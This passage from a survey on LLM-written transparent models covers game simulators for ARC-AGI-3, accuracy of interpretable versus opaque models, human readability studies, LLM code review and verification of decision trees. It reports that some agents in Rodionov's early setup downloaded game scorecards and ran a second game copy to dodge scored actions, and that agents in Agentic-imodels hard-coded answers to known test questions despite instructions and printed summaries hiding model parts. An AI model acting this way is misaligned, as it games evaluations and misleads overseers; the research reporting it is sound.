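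Lehrach and colleagues then tested the code world model in 100 matches per game against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the same rules and records but chose its moves directly. The code world model won in all five games without hidden information, including two that the researchers had invented, and did about as well in them as a planner that used the true rules. With hidden information, it beat or matched Gemini in four of five games in the easier version and in all five in the harder one.

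Some of the code's advantage comes from Gemini's failure to make valid moves. A player who doesn't make one in time forfeits, and Gemini forfeited often at gin rummy. This explains how the code could win that game even though its model of it, after 500 LLM calls, still got about a quarter of the test moves wrong. The researchers blame these errors on the game's long scoring procedure, in which players group their cards, add leftover cards to each other's groups and compare what remains.

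### Where simulators go wrong

Small errors add up when a planner looks far ahead, as they do in a tree of questions. The model for Hand of War, another invented card game, predicted 98% of test moves correctly, but if its errors were independent, it would get 30 moves in a row right only 55% of the time. The errors probably cluster instead in unusual situations that the five recorded games didn't include. That may be better for ordinary play, but it makes the faults harder to find by testing.

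Physical motion is harder to simulate than a board game. A chess move has one correct result, so a test can require an exact match. Even a good simulator of a swinging pole will almost never match a measured angle to the last decimal place, so the test has to allow some error. A wrong law can pass such a test, much as the tumour equations with the wrong growth terms fitted their data well. Small errors can also grow. If an error in the angle doubles every ten steps, 0.1 degrees becomes 3.2 degrees after 50 steps, and the planner may push the wrong way.

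Courtis and colleagues tested their world models only in games with discrete moves and no randomness. They expect continuous or random environments to require significant extensions.

### Learning an unknown game

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small video games that come with no instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. At each step, the player sees a grid of coloured squares and chooses an action. Each completed level scores 100(*h*/*a*)² points, up to a cap, where *h* is a human baseline for the number of actions and *a* is the number the agent used. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25. Simulating a plan in code uses no actions, so a world model could be very useful.

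*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, May 2026) describes a coding agent that writes a simulator, a planner, and a function that draws the simulated state as a grid. The agent checks the simulator by replaying all its past actions and comparing the resulting grids with those from the game, and it regularly simplifies the code. With GPT-5.5, it completed 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.1%. Rodionov suggests that the agent sometimes committed too early to a wrong model and kept refining it instead of considering alternatives.

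Courtis and colleagues addressed this with a running count of what each action does to each type of object. The agent is more likely to test actions that have had mixed results or that it has rarely tried. With Claude Opus 4.8, their system scored 78.4%, compared with 58.2% without the counts.

Neither result shows that the agent needs a simulator. A coding agent could instead keep notes in ordinary language and write short scripts when it needs to calculate something. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, July 2026) compared four versions of a simpler agent. The first had to maintain only a written description of the game. The others added a simulator, then regular simplification, then replay tests with a fixed program structure. The table shows their scores with two models at two levels of reasoning effort.

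| What the agent must maintain | GPT-5.4, high | GPT-5.4, extra high | GPT-5.5, high | GPT-5.5, extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 34.2 | 40.7 | 58.9 | 72.5 |
| Description and simulator | 33.5 | 44.7 | 51.2 | 69.7 |
| Same, with simplification | 30.6 | 53.1 | 58.4 | 73.1 |
| Same, with replay tests | 39.2 | 53.7 | 65.6 | 74.8 |

A simulator alone clearly helped in only one of the four settings, and it lowered the score in both settings with GPT-5.5. The full set of requirements always did best, but a stronger model or more reasoning usually helped more. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the agent with only a written description completed every public level and scored 96.0. The agent with the tested simulator scored 98.8 but used more than three times as much compute by Rodionov's measure. He concludes that the agent doesn't need the simulator, at least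 for this model on these games.

These games are all public and came out before GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the models may have seen them in training. Each version also played each game only once. These are good reasons to distrust small differences between versions, but they don't undermine the main finding that a strong agent can do well without a persistent simulator.

Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026) also found in *Tycho* that a more accurate simulator didn't always lead to better play. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the same 25 games with four ways of maintaining a model of each game. In two of them, a separate LLM agent called the builder wrote and repaired this model.

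| Who maintains the simulator | Score | Changes predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 79.1 | n/a |
| The agent that plays | 85.4 | 13.9% |
| A builder, when the player asks | 88.5 | 16.2% |
| A builder, automatically after errors | 83.1 | 88.1% |

The best player's simulator usually predicted the next grid incorrectly. A simulator can be wrong about details that don't matter, such as a counter at the edge of the screen, and one that predicts every movement correctly may still encode the wrong goal. The comparison isn't entirely fair to automatic repair, which hit the limit on LLM calls in five games. Its simulator was also ready to run before only 52% of moves, and the 88.1% accuracy covers only those moves. Still, prediction accuracy is clearly a poor guide to how well an agent will play.

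### When the program keeps changing

AutoHarness and the card-game system finish their code before play starts, so someone can review the code that will make every decision. The ARC-AGI-3 agents rewrite their programs during play, so a reviewer who approved the simulator for level 1 hasn't seen the one the agent uses on level 3. Courtis and colleagues found that a program organised around their counts needed only a small edit when one object's behaviour changed, but new mechanics in later levels usually required significant changes to several parts of the code.

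A reviewer who kept up with every version might still learn little about what the agent will do next. Rodionov's May agent had a tool that ran a plan one step at a time and stopped if the game departed from the simulator's prediction, but the agent could bypass this tool and act directly. In the best Opus 4.8 run of Lehmann and colleagues, the agent took 10,354 actions. The builder recommended a specific next action 68 times, and the agent followed 35 of these recommendations exactly. The LLM made the decisions, though it may have consulted the simulator in other ways.

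Reading the simulator also doesn't reveal what else the agent does on the computer, because the simulator describes only the game. In an early version of Rodionov's setup, an agent appears to have found out which public game it was playing and downloaded a scorecard or related material from the internet. Another seems to have started a second copy of the game to try out moves without using up scored actions. Rodionov discarded those results and closed the loopholes.

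One could turn such a program into a fixed artifact by stopping the rewriting, reviewing the final simulator and planner, and running them without the LLM. The review would need more than replay tests, which cover only situations the agent has already met. Any later change would also need review, as it would for a spam filter. This could work for a machine whose behaviour rarely changes. But in a game that introduces new mechanics on most levels, the agent would have to wait for a reviewer on most of them.

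## How much accuracy does transparency cost?

Cynthia Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that logistic regression and short rule lists often predict about as well as neural networks and large collections of trees when the data form a table of meaningful variables, such as age and number of past arrests. She rejected as a myth the common assumption that a model simple enough to read must be less accurate than a complex one.

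One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether police will arrest someone again. It needs more than 130 facts about each person. According to Rudin, three if-then rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest equally well. The rules may do better in practice, because people enter the facts by hand and the rules need fewer of them. If people get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

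Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms her team tried performed within 1% of each other. By reading the models, the team found errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data was generated, and fixing these improved the predictions significantly. The team's most accurate models were short and used meaningful variables. These results are a good reason to build a readable model early in a project, but they are weaker evidence for deploying one, because an opaque model can also be trained on the corrected data.

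Rudin hadn't come across a high-stakes decision that needed a completely opaque model, but her projects were in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, where much of the data comes in tables. She accepted that deep learning had brought major gains in computer vision, and she didn't claim that transparent models are always as accurate as opaque ones.

### When many models fit about equally well

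There is also a theoretical argument for expecting simple models to do well. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman described the "Rashomon effect", in which many different models fit the same data about equally well. The name comes from a film whose witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) builds on this with the Rashomon set, which contains every model *f* in a class *F* that comes close to the lowest error in the class:

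error(*f*) ≤ lowest error in *F* + *θ*

The user chooses *θ*, the extra error that still counts as close. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) uses the set to argue that an accurate simple model exists:

1. Suppose the set is large enough to contain a "ball", meaning some good model together with every model within a distance *δ* of it.
2. Suppose also that every model in the complex class has a simple model within *δ* of it.
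3. Then the ball contains a simple model, and this model is nearly as accurate as the best complex one.

Suppose the best model for approving loans is wrong about 20% of applicants, and the lender would accept 21%. Any model that gives the same answer as the best one for at least 99% of applicants is wrong about at most 21%, so it is in the set. If a short rule list is among these models, the lender can use it. But three rules may not agree with a complicated model that often, in which case the second condition fails. If the lender would accept 25%, agreement on 95% of applicants would be enough.

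*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* assumes these conditions, so someone has to argue that they hold for a given dataset. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) gives a reason they might hold, which is that outcomes depend partly on chance. If two defendants have identical records and police rearrest only one of them, no model based on those records can be right about both. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) summarises the argument: this noise makes it easier to overfit, which pushes analysts toward simpler classes of model. In a simpler class, a larger share of the models are nearly as accurate as the best one, which makes it likely that even simpler models do about as well. The 2023 paper measured this share on 19 datasets, for trees and linear models of different complexity.

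It concludes that anyone who suspects some noise in their data can expect simpler models to perform well. Almost all data contain some noise, so this is too broad to be much of a guide. The argument also doesn't show how to find the simple model, and it gives little reason to expect one to perform well where outcomes are nearly certain. People rarely disagree about whether a picture shows a 5 or an 8, so if a model gets 3% of digits wrong, chance can't explain most of its errors.

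### Comparisons on tables

In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) tested the claimed trade-off on 20 public tables, ten for predicting a yes-or-no answer and ten for predicting a number. They compared seven kinds of generalized additive model (GAM) with linear models, single decision trees and five opaque methods (random forests, two neural networks, XGBoost and CatBoost). XGBoost and CatBoost add up many trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the earlier ones. After 68,500 runs, including a search for good settings, Kruschel and colleagues concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" on tabular data.

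*Comparative Evaluation of Interpretable ML Models* (Zschech et al., 2022), an earlier study by an overlapping team, shows how large the gaps can be on individual tables. On seven yes-or-no tasks, the best GAM trailed the best opaque model by at most 0.012 in F1 score. The strongest GAM overall was the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which builds its curves from many small trees and adds a few terms for pairs of features. It beat every opaque model at predicting car prices and crime rates. Its error in predicting hourly bike rentals was 0.060, compared with 0.041 for XGBoost. Zschech et al. call this difference marginal, but the EBM's error was 46% higher.

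Models more compact than an EBM lose more accuracy. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), an EBM nearly matched two boosted-tree methods on 24 real tables, with an AUC of 0.908 against 0.909 for the best method. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On a larger set of 40 tables, two models more compact than the EBM trailed it and the boosted trees by an average of 0.6 to 1.4 points.

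The best class of transparent model also depends on the dataset. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares transparent methods on 216 tabular datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression were consistently strong at predicting numbers, but the ranking of methods varied across yes-or-no tasks. Someone who tries only a decision tree may therefore blame transparency for a loss of accuracy that another transparent model would avoid.

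If future data will differ from the training data, ordinary tests may even overstate how much accuracy transparent models lose. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) cut a connected region out of each of 40 tables, trained models on the rest, and tested them on the missing region. Their own GAM's performance fell less than that of LightGBM, another boosted-tree method. However, this GAM can include a term for every pair of features, so it may be hard to understand despite its transparent form.

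### Where short models fall behind

A table column such as "age" is meaningful by itself, but a single pixel or instant of sound means almost nothing. Moving the camera slightly changes nearly every pixel in a photo of a flower, though the photo still shows the same flower. A model given raw input like this has to work out meaningful quantities before it can apply any rules, and neural networks learn to do this from examples.

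Many tasks also have a long list of rare cases. Suppose ten rules are right 80% of the time, and each doubling of the number of rules halves the remaining errors. Reaching 97.5% would take 80 rules, and reaching 99.7% would take 640. No model can learn the rarest patterns from a small dataset, so a ten-rule model is only slightly less accurate than a network there. With more data, a network can learn those patterns, but the ten-rule model doesn't improve. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes similar limits for specific models. GAMs lose accuracy when the outcome depends on combinations of many features, and decision trees are less accurate than networks on very large datasets with poorly defined features.

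Segerie and Gédéon, who proposed building plainly coded AI, accept that people haven't been able to master Go or ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, without deep learning. But they argue that a program can improve without getting longer. By their account, the chess program Stockfish was already superhuman before it first used a neural network in 2020, and it had gained more than 700 rating points while its code stayed about the same length. But Stockfish can compensate for crude evaluations by searching through huge numbers of positions, and an image classifier has nothing comparable to search.

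They also tried to build an image classifier out of understandable parts, to recognise one kind of flower from ImageNet. They trained one small network to detect petals and another to detect the disk in the middle, and used these to build a flower-head detector that was about 85% accurate. On a test with equal numbers of flowers and other images, the full classifier was right 76% of the time and a network trained end to end was right 92% of the time, so the classifier built from parts made three times as many errors. Its parts are still networks, so a reader knows what each one is supposed to detect but not how.

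The exact gap is uncertain. A commenter on the post quotes the result as 79%, apparently from an earlier version. In the quoted text, the composed networks have up to 1,000 neurons each and the end-to-end network has 1,000 parameters. A network with 1,000 parameters is normally much smaller than one with 1,000 neurons, and the commenter asks whether the sizes are a mistake. The post now lists 1,000 parameters for both, although another passage still mentions 1,000 neurons. The experiment was a quick prototype on a single class of image, and a larger effort might narrow the gap.

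### The gap by kind of task

The table puts these results next to those for the artifacts in earlier sections.

| Task | Artifact | Opaque baseline | Gap | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven yes-or-no tables | Best GAM | Best opaque model | At most 0.012 in F1 | 3,276 to 103,904 rows |
| Hourly bike rentals | EBM, error 0.060 | XGBoost, error 0.041 | 46% more error | 17,379 rows |
| Atari Pong | VIPER tree, 21 points | Teacher network, 21 points | None | Simulated play |
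| 16 one-player text games | Python policies, 0.870 | GPT-5.2-High, 0.844 | Code ahead by 0.026 | About 89 rounds of search per game |
| Simulated running (HalfCheetah) | Tree, reward 5,023 | Teacher network, 8,898 | 44% less reward | Simulated play |
| Topic or sentiment of short texts | Aug-Linear, 87.7% | Fine-tuned BERT, 92.9% | 5.2 points | 8,530 texts in one of four datasets |
| Identifying details in court decisions | 22 rules, 71.9% found | Trained network, 91.9% found | 20 points | Test on 127 decisions |
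| Handwritten digits | LeaPR forest, 96.9% | Neural network, 98.8% | 1.9 points | Up to 60,000 images |
| Photos of a flower | Composed networks, 76% | End-to-end network, 92% | 16 points | Not given |
| Stockfish's chess moves | LeaPR forest, 33.5% | Transformer, 58.5% | 25 points | 200,000 positions for LeaPR, 500 million for the transformer |

The rows use different measures, so 44% less reward isn't necessarily worse than missing 20% more names. Still, most of the losses on tabular data and small games are slight or zero. The effect of more data is clearest in chess, where the transformer kept improving with it and LeaPR's forests barely improved.

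The amount of data explains only some of the differences in accuracy. The court rules had to find names, which have no fixed format, and the running robot's tree had a size limit. In Pong, the tree received positions and speeds instead of pixels, so it didn't have to extract them from images, which is the part of the task that a tree does worst.

Equation discovery is missing because LLM-SRBench scores formulas against a known answer rather than an opaque predictor. CLIPPER is missing because Kumar and colleagues mainly compared it with other rule and tree learners. They also took its eight tables from Kruschel and colleagues' collection, which they considered appropriate for interpretable models. CLIPPER's results therefore show that an LLM can write good rules for such tables, but not how much accuracy those rules lose compared with the best opaque model.

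### How a comparison can mislead

The accuracy gap between a transparent model and an opaque one can look small because the opaque model was not tuned. *TabArena* (2025) ranks methods for tables with Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. A tuned EBM rates 1236, about the same as XGBoost with default settings (1229), but tuned XGBoost rates 1409. By the usual Elo formula, tuned XGBoost would beat the tuned EBM on about 73% of tables. Zschech et al. mostly used default settings, so the gaps they report may be too small. Kruschel and colleagues tuned all their models, which makes their conclusion more reliable on this point.

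The same problem affects *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025), which reviewed 143 papers comparing GAMs with neural networks on 430 datasets in total and found no consistent winner. The networks tended to do better with more data and more variables, though this advantage was smaller in later studies. But according to Burning Cost (2026), a blog about insurance pricing, the median network in the review had only 21 parameters. That is smaller than many of the transparent models in this field, so the review can't show how GAMs compare with large modern networks.

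A comparison can also unfairly favour the opaque model. Rudin gives the example of testing a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 against a deep network from 2018.

An LLM that writes the artifact may have been trained on the test data, a problem that GAMs fitted by ordinary software don't have. Kumar and colleagues checked for this by hiding names and using newer text labels. They also chose CLIPPER's prompts and settings on ten separate tables, which prevents the researchers from tuning the system to the test tasks but doesn't rule out that the LLM memorized them. The hospital and lymphoma studies used unpublished data, which is a stronger safeguard. The text games in Lou and colleagues' AutoHarness tests include famous ones such as 2048 and Minesweeper, so the LLM's training data probably included good strategies for them. GPT-5.2's training data probably did too, so the comparison is fair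 for those games but a poor guide to unfamiliar ones.

An average score can hide rare but serious errors. On Zschech et al.'s stroke data, seven of the 11 models, some transparent and some opaque, had an F1 score of 0.928. Only 249 of the 5,110 patients in this public dataset had had a stroke. A model that predicted "no stroke" for everyone would also score 0.928 if the researchers weighted each class's F1 by its size, as their figures suggest they did. The seven models may have tied because they all missed nearly every stroke.

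Few of the studies check for this. Butler and colleagues did so by reporting accuracy separately for risky and safe borrowers, and Bastani and colleagues by formally checking their small Pong tree.

Finally, the baseline may be weaker than the model that the artifact would replace. Aug-Linear trails BERT by five points, but BERT dates from 2018, and someone choosing a text classifier today could use a much stronger network. LeaPR's chess forest trails a transformer that itself matches Stockfish on only 58.5% of moves, and anyone who wants the best moves would run Stockfish. For tabular data, XGBoost may no longer be the right baseline. AIMultiple, an industry analyst, ran a benchmark on large numeric tables in which several networks pretrained for tabular data averaged an AUC of 99.6%, compared with 97.0% for XGBoost. These figures need independent confirmation, but if they are right, studies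 that use boosted trees as their strongest baseline understate how much accuracy is lost by choosing a transparent model.

AutoHarness's comparison is closer to the choice a user would face, because GPT-5.2-High is a general model that someone might have used to play the games. Stronger models have come out since, though.

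## Can people still read the artifacts at useful sizes?

Making a transparent model more accurate often means making it longer, which gives reviewers more to read. The table shows estimated reading times for some artifacts from earlier sections, assuming that a reviewer reads 200 lines an hour and that each node of a tree takes one line.

| Artifact | Lines | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Ten spam rules of four lines each | 40 | 12 minutes |
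| VIPER's tree for Pong | 769 | 4 hours |
| LeaPR's features for one chess model | 50,000 | 250 hours |
| Full translation of a four-layer transformer | 16,201,616 | 81,000 hours |

At 40 hours a week, reviewing the chess features would take more than six weeks, and reviewing the transformer would take about 40 years. These estimates leave out the time needed to study how the parts interact. A chess model can use 1,000 features, and spending one minute on each pair would take another 8,325 hours.

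### One decision or the whole model

As Lipton pointed out, following one decision takes much less work than understanding the whole model. VIPER's Pong tree contains 384 questions, but if it were balanced, each action would depend on only eight or nine of them.

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, found a similar difference when they asked 69 people 98 questions about decision trees. The depth of the deepest leaf a person had to reach to answer mattered more than the number of leaves or the number of branches at each split. A large tree can therefore stay usable for someone who wants to know why it rejected one loan application. But the trees in the main tasks had only 3 to 11 leaves, so the study can't show how people cope with the 385 leaves of the Pong tree.

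Some artifacts take many steps to reach even a single decision. LeaPR's final predictor is a forest of 500 trees, so tracing one chess evaluation means following 500 paths and averaging the results.

The format of a model also affects how easily people can use it. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared decision tables with binary trees, ordinary rules and oblique rules, which test weighted sums. People answered more accurately, quickly and confidently with the tables, and preferred them. According to Piltaver and colleagues, the participants were business students who had never used any of these formats. They had to classify cases, check statements against a model, and decide whether two models were equivalent.

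A decision table lists combinations of conditions with the outcome for each:

| Contains a link? | Known sender? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Not spam |
| Yes | No | Spam |
| No | Yes | Not spam |
| No | No | Not spam |

The reader finds the one matching row and doesn't have to work out which rule takes priority. People read this format best, but it can grow very quickly. A full table for ten yes-or-no conditions has 1,024 rows, although some rows can be merged, as the last two here could be.

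### Does a clear model help the people who use it?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on this question with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Within each group, some saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. The two models gave the same rounded prices for nearly all the apartments, so differences in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

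In the first two experiments, people who saw the two-feature model with its weights were best at guessing what it would predict. But they did not follow its predictions more closely, even though accepting every price it predicted for ordinary apartments would have made them more accurate.

The researchers also included apartments that the model priced badly. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. In a 726-square-foot, one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, the two extra bathrooms added $700,000, almost as much as the whole floor area. One might expect people who could see these weights to notice the problem more often.

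| Experiment | People | Change in design | Effect of visible weights on correcting the three-bathroom price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | None | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices reduced to typical US levels | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | People first made their own estimates | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning about unusual apartments | Worse without the warning, no clear difference with it |

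Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that people overlooked the odd combination of rooms because the weights gave them too much to look at. In the fourth experiment, a short warning removed the disadvantage, which supports this explanation. The third experiment suggests that having people commit to an estimate before they see the model's could also help.

The participants were members of the public making quick judgements about one apartment at a time. An auditor who reads a model before deployment has a different job, and the same study includes a small example of it. The researchers saw from the weights that the model would overvalue bathrooms, and they used this to design the three-bathroom apartment. They note that this would have been harder with an opaque model. Visible weights therefore helped experts search for a failure, even though they sometimes hindered ordinary users.

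### What slows readers down

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured which kinds of complexity slowed readers down the most. They wrote rule sets that recommended food or medicine for imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants predicted a recommendation, checked one, or worked out whether it would still be right after one fact about the alien changed.

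Each extra line added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, but the effect was statistically clear in only one of the two settings. Each new concept added about six seconds. A concept here is a combination of conditions that the rules use more than once, such as "unknown sender and account less than a week old" in a spam filter. Repeating the same condition in several rules had no clear effect.

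Giving a concept its own name and definition slowed people by about 8 seconds for food and 13 for medicine. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that separate definitions may make a rule set harder to scan.

Size had no clear effect on accuracy, perhaps because the instructions put accuracy ahead of speed. People were slower and less accurate when they had to work out the effect of a changed fact than when they predicted a recommendation. This is a problem for safety reviews, which depend on questions such as whether a loan decision would change if only the applicant's postcode did.

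The results probably overstate how well ordinary readers do. Only 367 of the 900 people recruited remained in the analysis, because most of the others failed the practice questions. Many of those who failed were rushing to get paid, but some may have found the rules too hard.

The largest rule set in the study had ten lines, apart from any separate definitions. CLIPPER's typical rule sets are close to that size, though a line of Python can be harder to follow than one of the study's rules about alien food. RuleChef's 22 rules for court decisions are beyond the tested range, and LeaPR's 50,000 lines are far beyond it. None of these experiments tested people on LLM-written code, so they don't show how well a reviewer would find faults in it.

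### When names and comments mislead

Readers of a long program save time by trusting its names and comments. Python functions often begin with a documentation string, a sentence that describes what the function is meant to compute. Python ignores that sentence when it runs the function, so nothing forces the two to agree. Here is an invented feature for a loan model:

```
def recent_missed_payments(history):
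    """Count payments missed in the last 12 months."""
    return sum(payment.missed for payment in history[:12])
```

The expression `history[:12]` takes the first 12 entries in the list. If the lender stores the newest payment first, the function matches its description. If the oldest comes first, the function counts payments missed in the first year of the account, so a borrower who missed payments ten years ago looks risky and one who stopped paying last spring looks safe.

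A reviewer can't find this fault by reading the function alone, because the order of the list is set elsewhere. Testing on accounts less than a year old won't reveal it either, because both versions count the same payments. The feature may even improve accuracy, since people who missed payments in their first year may be more likely to default later. A statistical procedure would then give it a useful weight, and the loan officer would tell applicants something false about why the model rejected them.

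One partial remedy is to remove the names and comments, have a second reader describe what the code computes, and compare that description with the first reader's. Running the function on a few records with known answers takes less effort, but the records need to include an old account with a recent missed payment.

### Models written for a language model to read

A printed summary can mislead in the same way as a comment, and *Agentic-imodels* provides a real example. Singh and colleagues wanted models that AI agents could read easily. They had coding agents repeatedly rewrite a Python class that fits a model to a table and prints a description of it. A program scored each version on two things:

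- its prediction error on 65 real tables, ranked against other models
- the share of questions about a fitted model that GPT-4o could answer from the printed description alone

A typical question asks what the model predicts for a given input, or what input would produce a given prediction. The agents worked with 43 questions, and the researchers kept another 157 for a final test.

The agents did very well by these measures. The table shows five of the models the researchers selected from nine runs. An error rank of 0 is best and 1 is worst.

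| Model | Error rank | Questions answered | What it prints | What makes the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HingeEBM | 0.19 | 71% | A linear equation | A piecewise-linear model plus a hidden EBM |
| DualPathSparseSymbolic | 0.29 | 71% | A short formula | A blend of tree ensembles and a linear model |
| HybridGAM | 0.29 | 68% | An additive model | The additive model plus a hidden forest |
| TeacherStudentRuleSpline | 0.36 | 80% | A short formula | Boosted trees |
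| TinyDTDepth2 | 0.59 | 71% | A tree with four leaves | The same tree |

For comparison, the large network TabPFN had a rank of 0.16, but GPT-4o could answer only 17% of the questions about it. HingeEBM seems nearly as accurate as TabPFN and as readable as a linear equation, but its equation isn't the whole model.

In a published example, the true effect of one variable, *x*₂, has a slope of 0.3 below zero and 1.5 above it. HingeEBM printed this, with coefficients rounded here:

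*y* = 1.97*x*₀ + 0.52*x*₁ + 1.54*x*₂ − 0.12

If *x*₀ and *x*₁ are 0 and *x*₂ is −2, this equation gives −3.2, but the true value is −0.6. The hidden part of the model corrects much of this kind of error when it makes predictions, but a reader who has only the equation would not know this. The equation's heading, "Ridge Regression", is also wrong, because HingeEBM uses two other methods.

The scoring system allowed this because it measured readability and accuracy on different data. The readability questions were about models fitted to artificial data, often from simple formulas that a linear equation describes well. The accuracy scores came from real tables, where the hidden part can contribute more to the predictions. A model class could therefore score well on both measures without producing a single fitted model that was both readable and accurate.

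Some agents cheated more directly by writing answers to the 43 known questions into their models' printed descriptions, despite an instruction not to. These models scored much lower on the held-out questions, which exposed the cheating.

Singh and colleagues openly describe the hidden components, and the printed summaries seem useful for data analysis. Four AI agents scored 8% to 73% higher on a benchmark of data-analysis tasks when they had access to the new models, with GPT-4o as the judge. A rough equation can help an analyst see which variables matter, but it is a poor basis for approving a model for deployment because it describes only part of what runs.

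### Does a machine reader count as oversight?

An LLM can read 50,000 lines in much less than 250 hours, so builders will be tempted to use one, and there is a good case for doing so. The LLM can do the slow search for faults and leave a person to judge the specific ones it reports. For example, if it reports that `recent_missed_payments` reads the wrong end of the list, a person can check that claim in a few minutes. Several organisations can also run different LLMs on the same code and compare their reports.

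Relying on an LLM to review the code is hardest to justify when the LLM reports no faults. A person who approves the code on that basis hasn't checked it and is trusting an opaque network, even though the program was built so that people wouldn't have to. The reviewing LLM may also miss the same faults as the LLM that wrote the code, especially if they are the same model.

The score can also depend on which language model reads the printout. When Singh and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.4, HingeEBM's score fell to 50% and an ordinary EBM's fell to almost zero. This was partly because GPT-5.4 often declined to answer when the printout lacked the information, whereas GPT-4o guessed and was sometimes right. The two readers still ranked the models similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. The researchers didn't test people and say it is unclear how well their score measures readability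 for humans.

An LLM can extend human oversight by pointing to faults that people then confirm. A report of no faults is weaker evidence, but a reviewer could measure how weak by planting 100 known faults in copies of the program and counting how many the LLM finds. If it finds only 60, a clean report shouldn't be very reassuring. Finding 98 would make a clean report more reassuring, at least about faults that resemble the planted ones.

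### Keeping the code short

The most direct way to limit size is to penalise it, as symbolic regression does, but the penalty has to apply to the code that makes the predictions. In *Agentic-imodels*, the agents mostly limited the length of the printout, and the hidden forests and EBMs were not penalised.

The penalty could also depend on how much each addition slows a reader down. The alien experiments suggest a penalty about six times as large for a new concept as for another line, although that ratio comes from very small rule sets.

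Dividing a program into modules reduces the number of interactions that a reader has to consider. Suppose a builder divides 1,000 features into 20 modules of 50, and each module passes on a single number. The reader then has to consider 24,500 pairs of features within modules and 190 pairs of modules, about a twentieth of the original 499,500 pairs. This works only if the modules interact through those numbers alone. Forcing them to do so may reduce accuracy, because the program can no longer use a combination of two features from different modules.

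Modules also need names, and named concepts slowed people down in Lage and colleagues' experiments. But each concept appeared only twice in the rules, so readers had little chance to benefit from learning it. A name should be more useful when a program uses it a hundred times.

A shared library can reduce the amount of code people have to read. Suppose a bank has 50 models of 1,000 lines each, and 800 of those lines do the same thing in every model. Moving them into a library cuts the total from 50,000 lines to 10,800, and the reading time from 250 hours to 54 at 200 lines an hour. But a fault in the library affects all 50 models. Updating the library also changes models that someone has already approved, so the bank has to keep those models on the old version or review them again.

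Refactoring means rewriting code without changing what it does, for example by merging two rules that nearly repeat each other. LLMs make this easy enough to do after every few additions. But a reviewer who knew the old version has to learn the new one, and any rewrite can accidentally change the program's behaviour.

Stockfish, the example from the proposal for plainly coded AI, rose in rating from 2748 in version 1.0 to 3528 in version 10, while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. That is a gain of 780 points, so the claim of more than 700 is right if the two ratings are comparable. By the usual Elo formula, version 10 would score about 99% against version 1.0. Part of the gain could come from hardware if the newer version ran on more processors.

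Version 1.0 was already a strong and complete program, so the constant length shows that people can improve a mature program without making it longer, but not that they can build a new one within the same limit. Lines can also become denser as programmers replace simple rules with more complicated ones.

At 200 lines an hour, 14,000 lines would take 70 hours to read, which is feasible for a small team. But Stockfish's developers accept changes partly on the results of automated test games, so some numbers may be in the code only because the program won more games with them. A reader could learn how the program searches and scores positions but still not be able to predict its next move, because it examines millions of positions before choosing a move.

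## Can an artifact be verified when its author is not trusted?

A reviewer who doesn't trust the LLM that wrote an artifact can read it, test it, or prove something about it. Reading can reveal that a loan model uses postcodes when it shouldn't, but readers get tired and miss things, especially in long programs. Testing shows what the artifact does only on the inputs tested. A proof covers every possible input, but only for a property that has been stated exactly. A separate program can check the proof, so it doesn't matter whether the proof's author is honest.

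### Checking a tree

Suppose an LLM writes this tree for choosing a drug, and a hospital wants to be sure that it never recommends drug A when the allergy flag is set:

```
Is the severity score above 7?
  Yes: drug A.
  No:  Is the allergy flag set?
         Yes: drug B.
         No:  drug A.
```

Each path through a tree is a list of conditions that must all hold. To look for a violation, a program takes each path that ends in drug A, adds the condition that the allergy flag is set, and checks whether any patient could meet them all.

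| Path to drug A | Added condition | Can a patient meet them all? |
|---|---|---|
| Severity > 7 | Allergy = 1 | Yes: severity 8, allergy 1 |
| Severity ≤ 7, allergy = 0 | Allergy = 1 | No |

The first path breaks the rule, and the program returns an example of a patient for whom this happens. If 2% of patients have a severity above 7 and 1% have the allergy, independently, only one patient in 5,000 exposes the fault, so a test on 1,000 random patients would miss it about 82% of the time.

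If the LLM moves the allergy question to the top and recommends drug B whenever the answer is yes, every path to drug A requires allergy = 0. No patient can then meet the added condition, so the property holds for every severity score, including untested scores.

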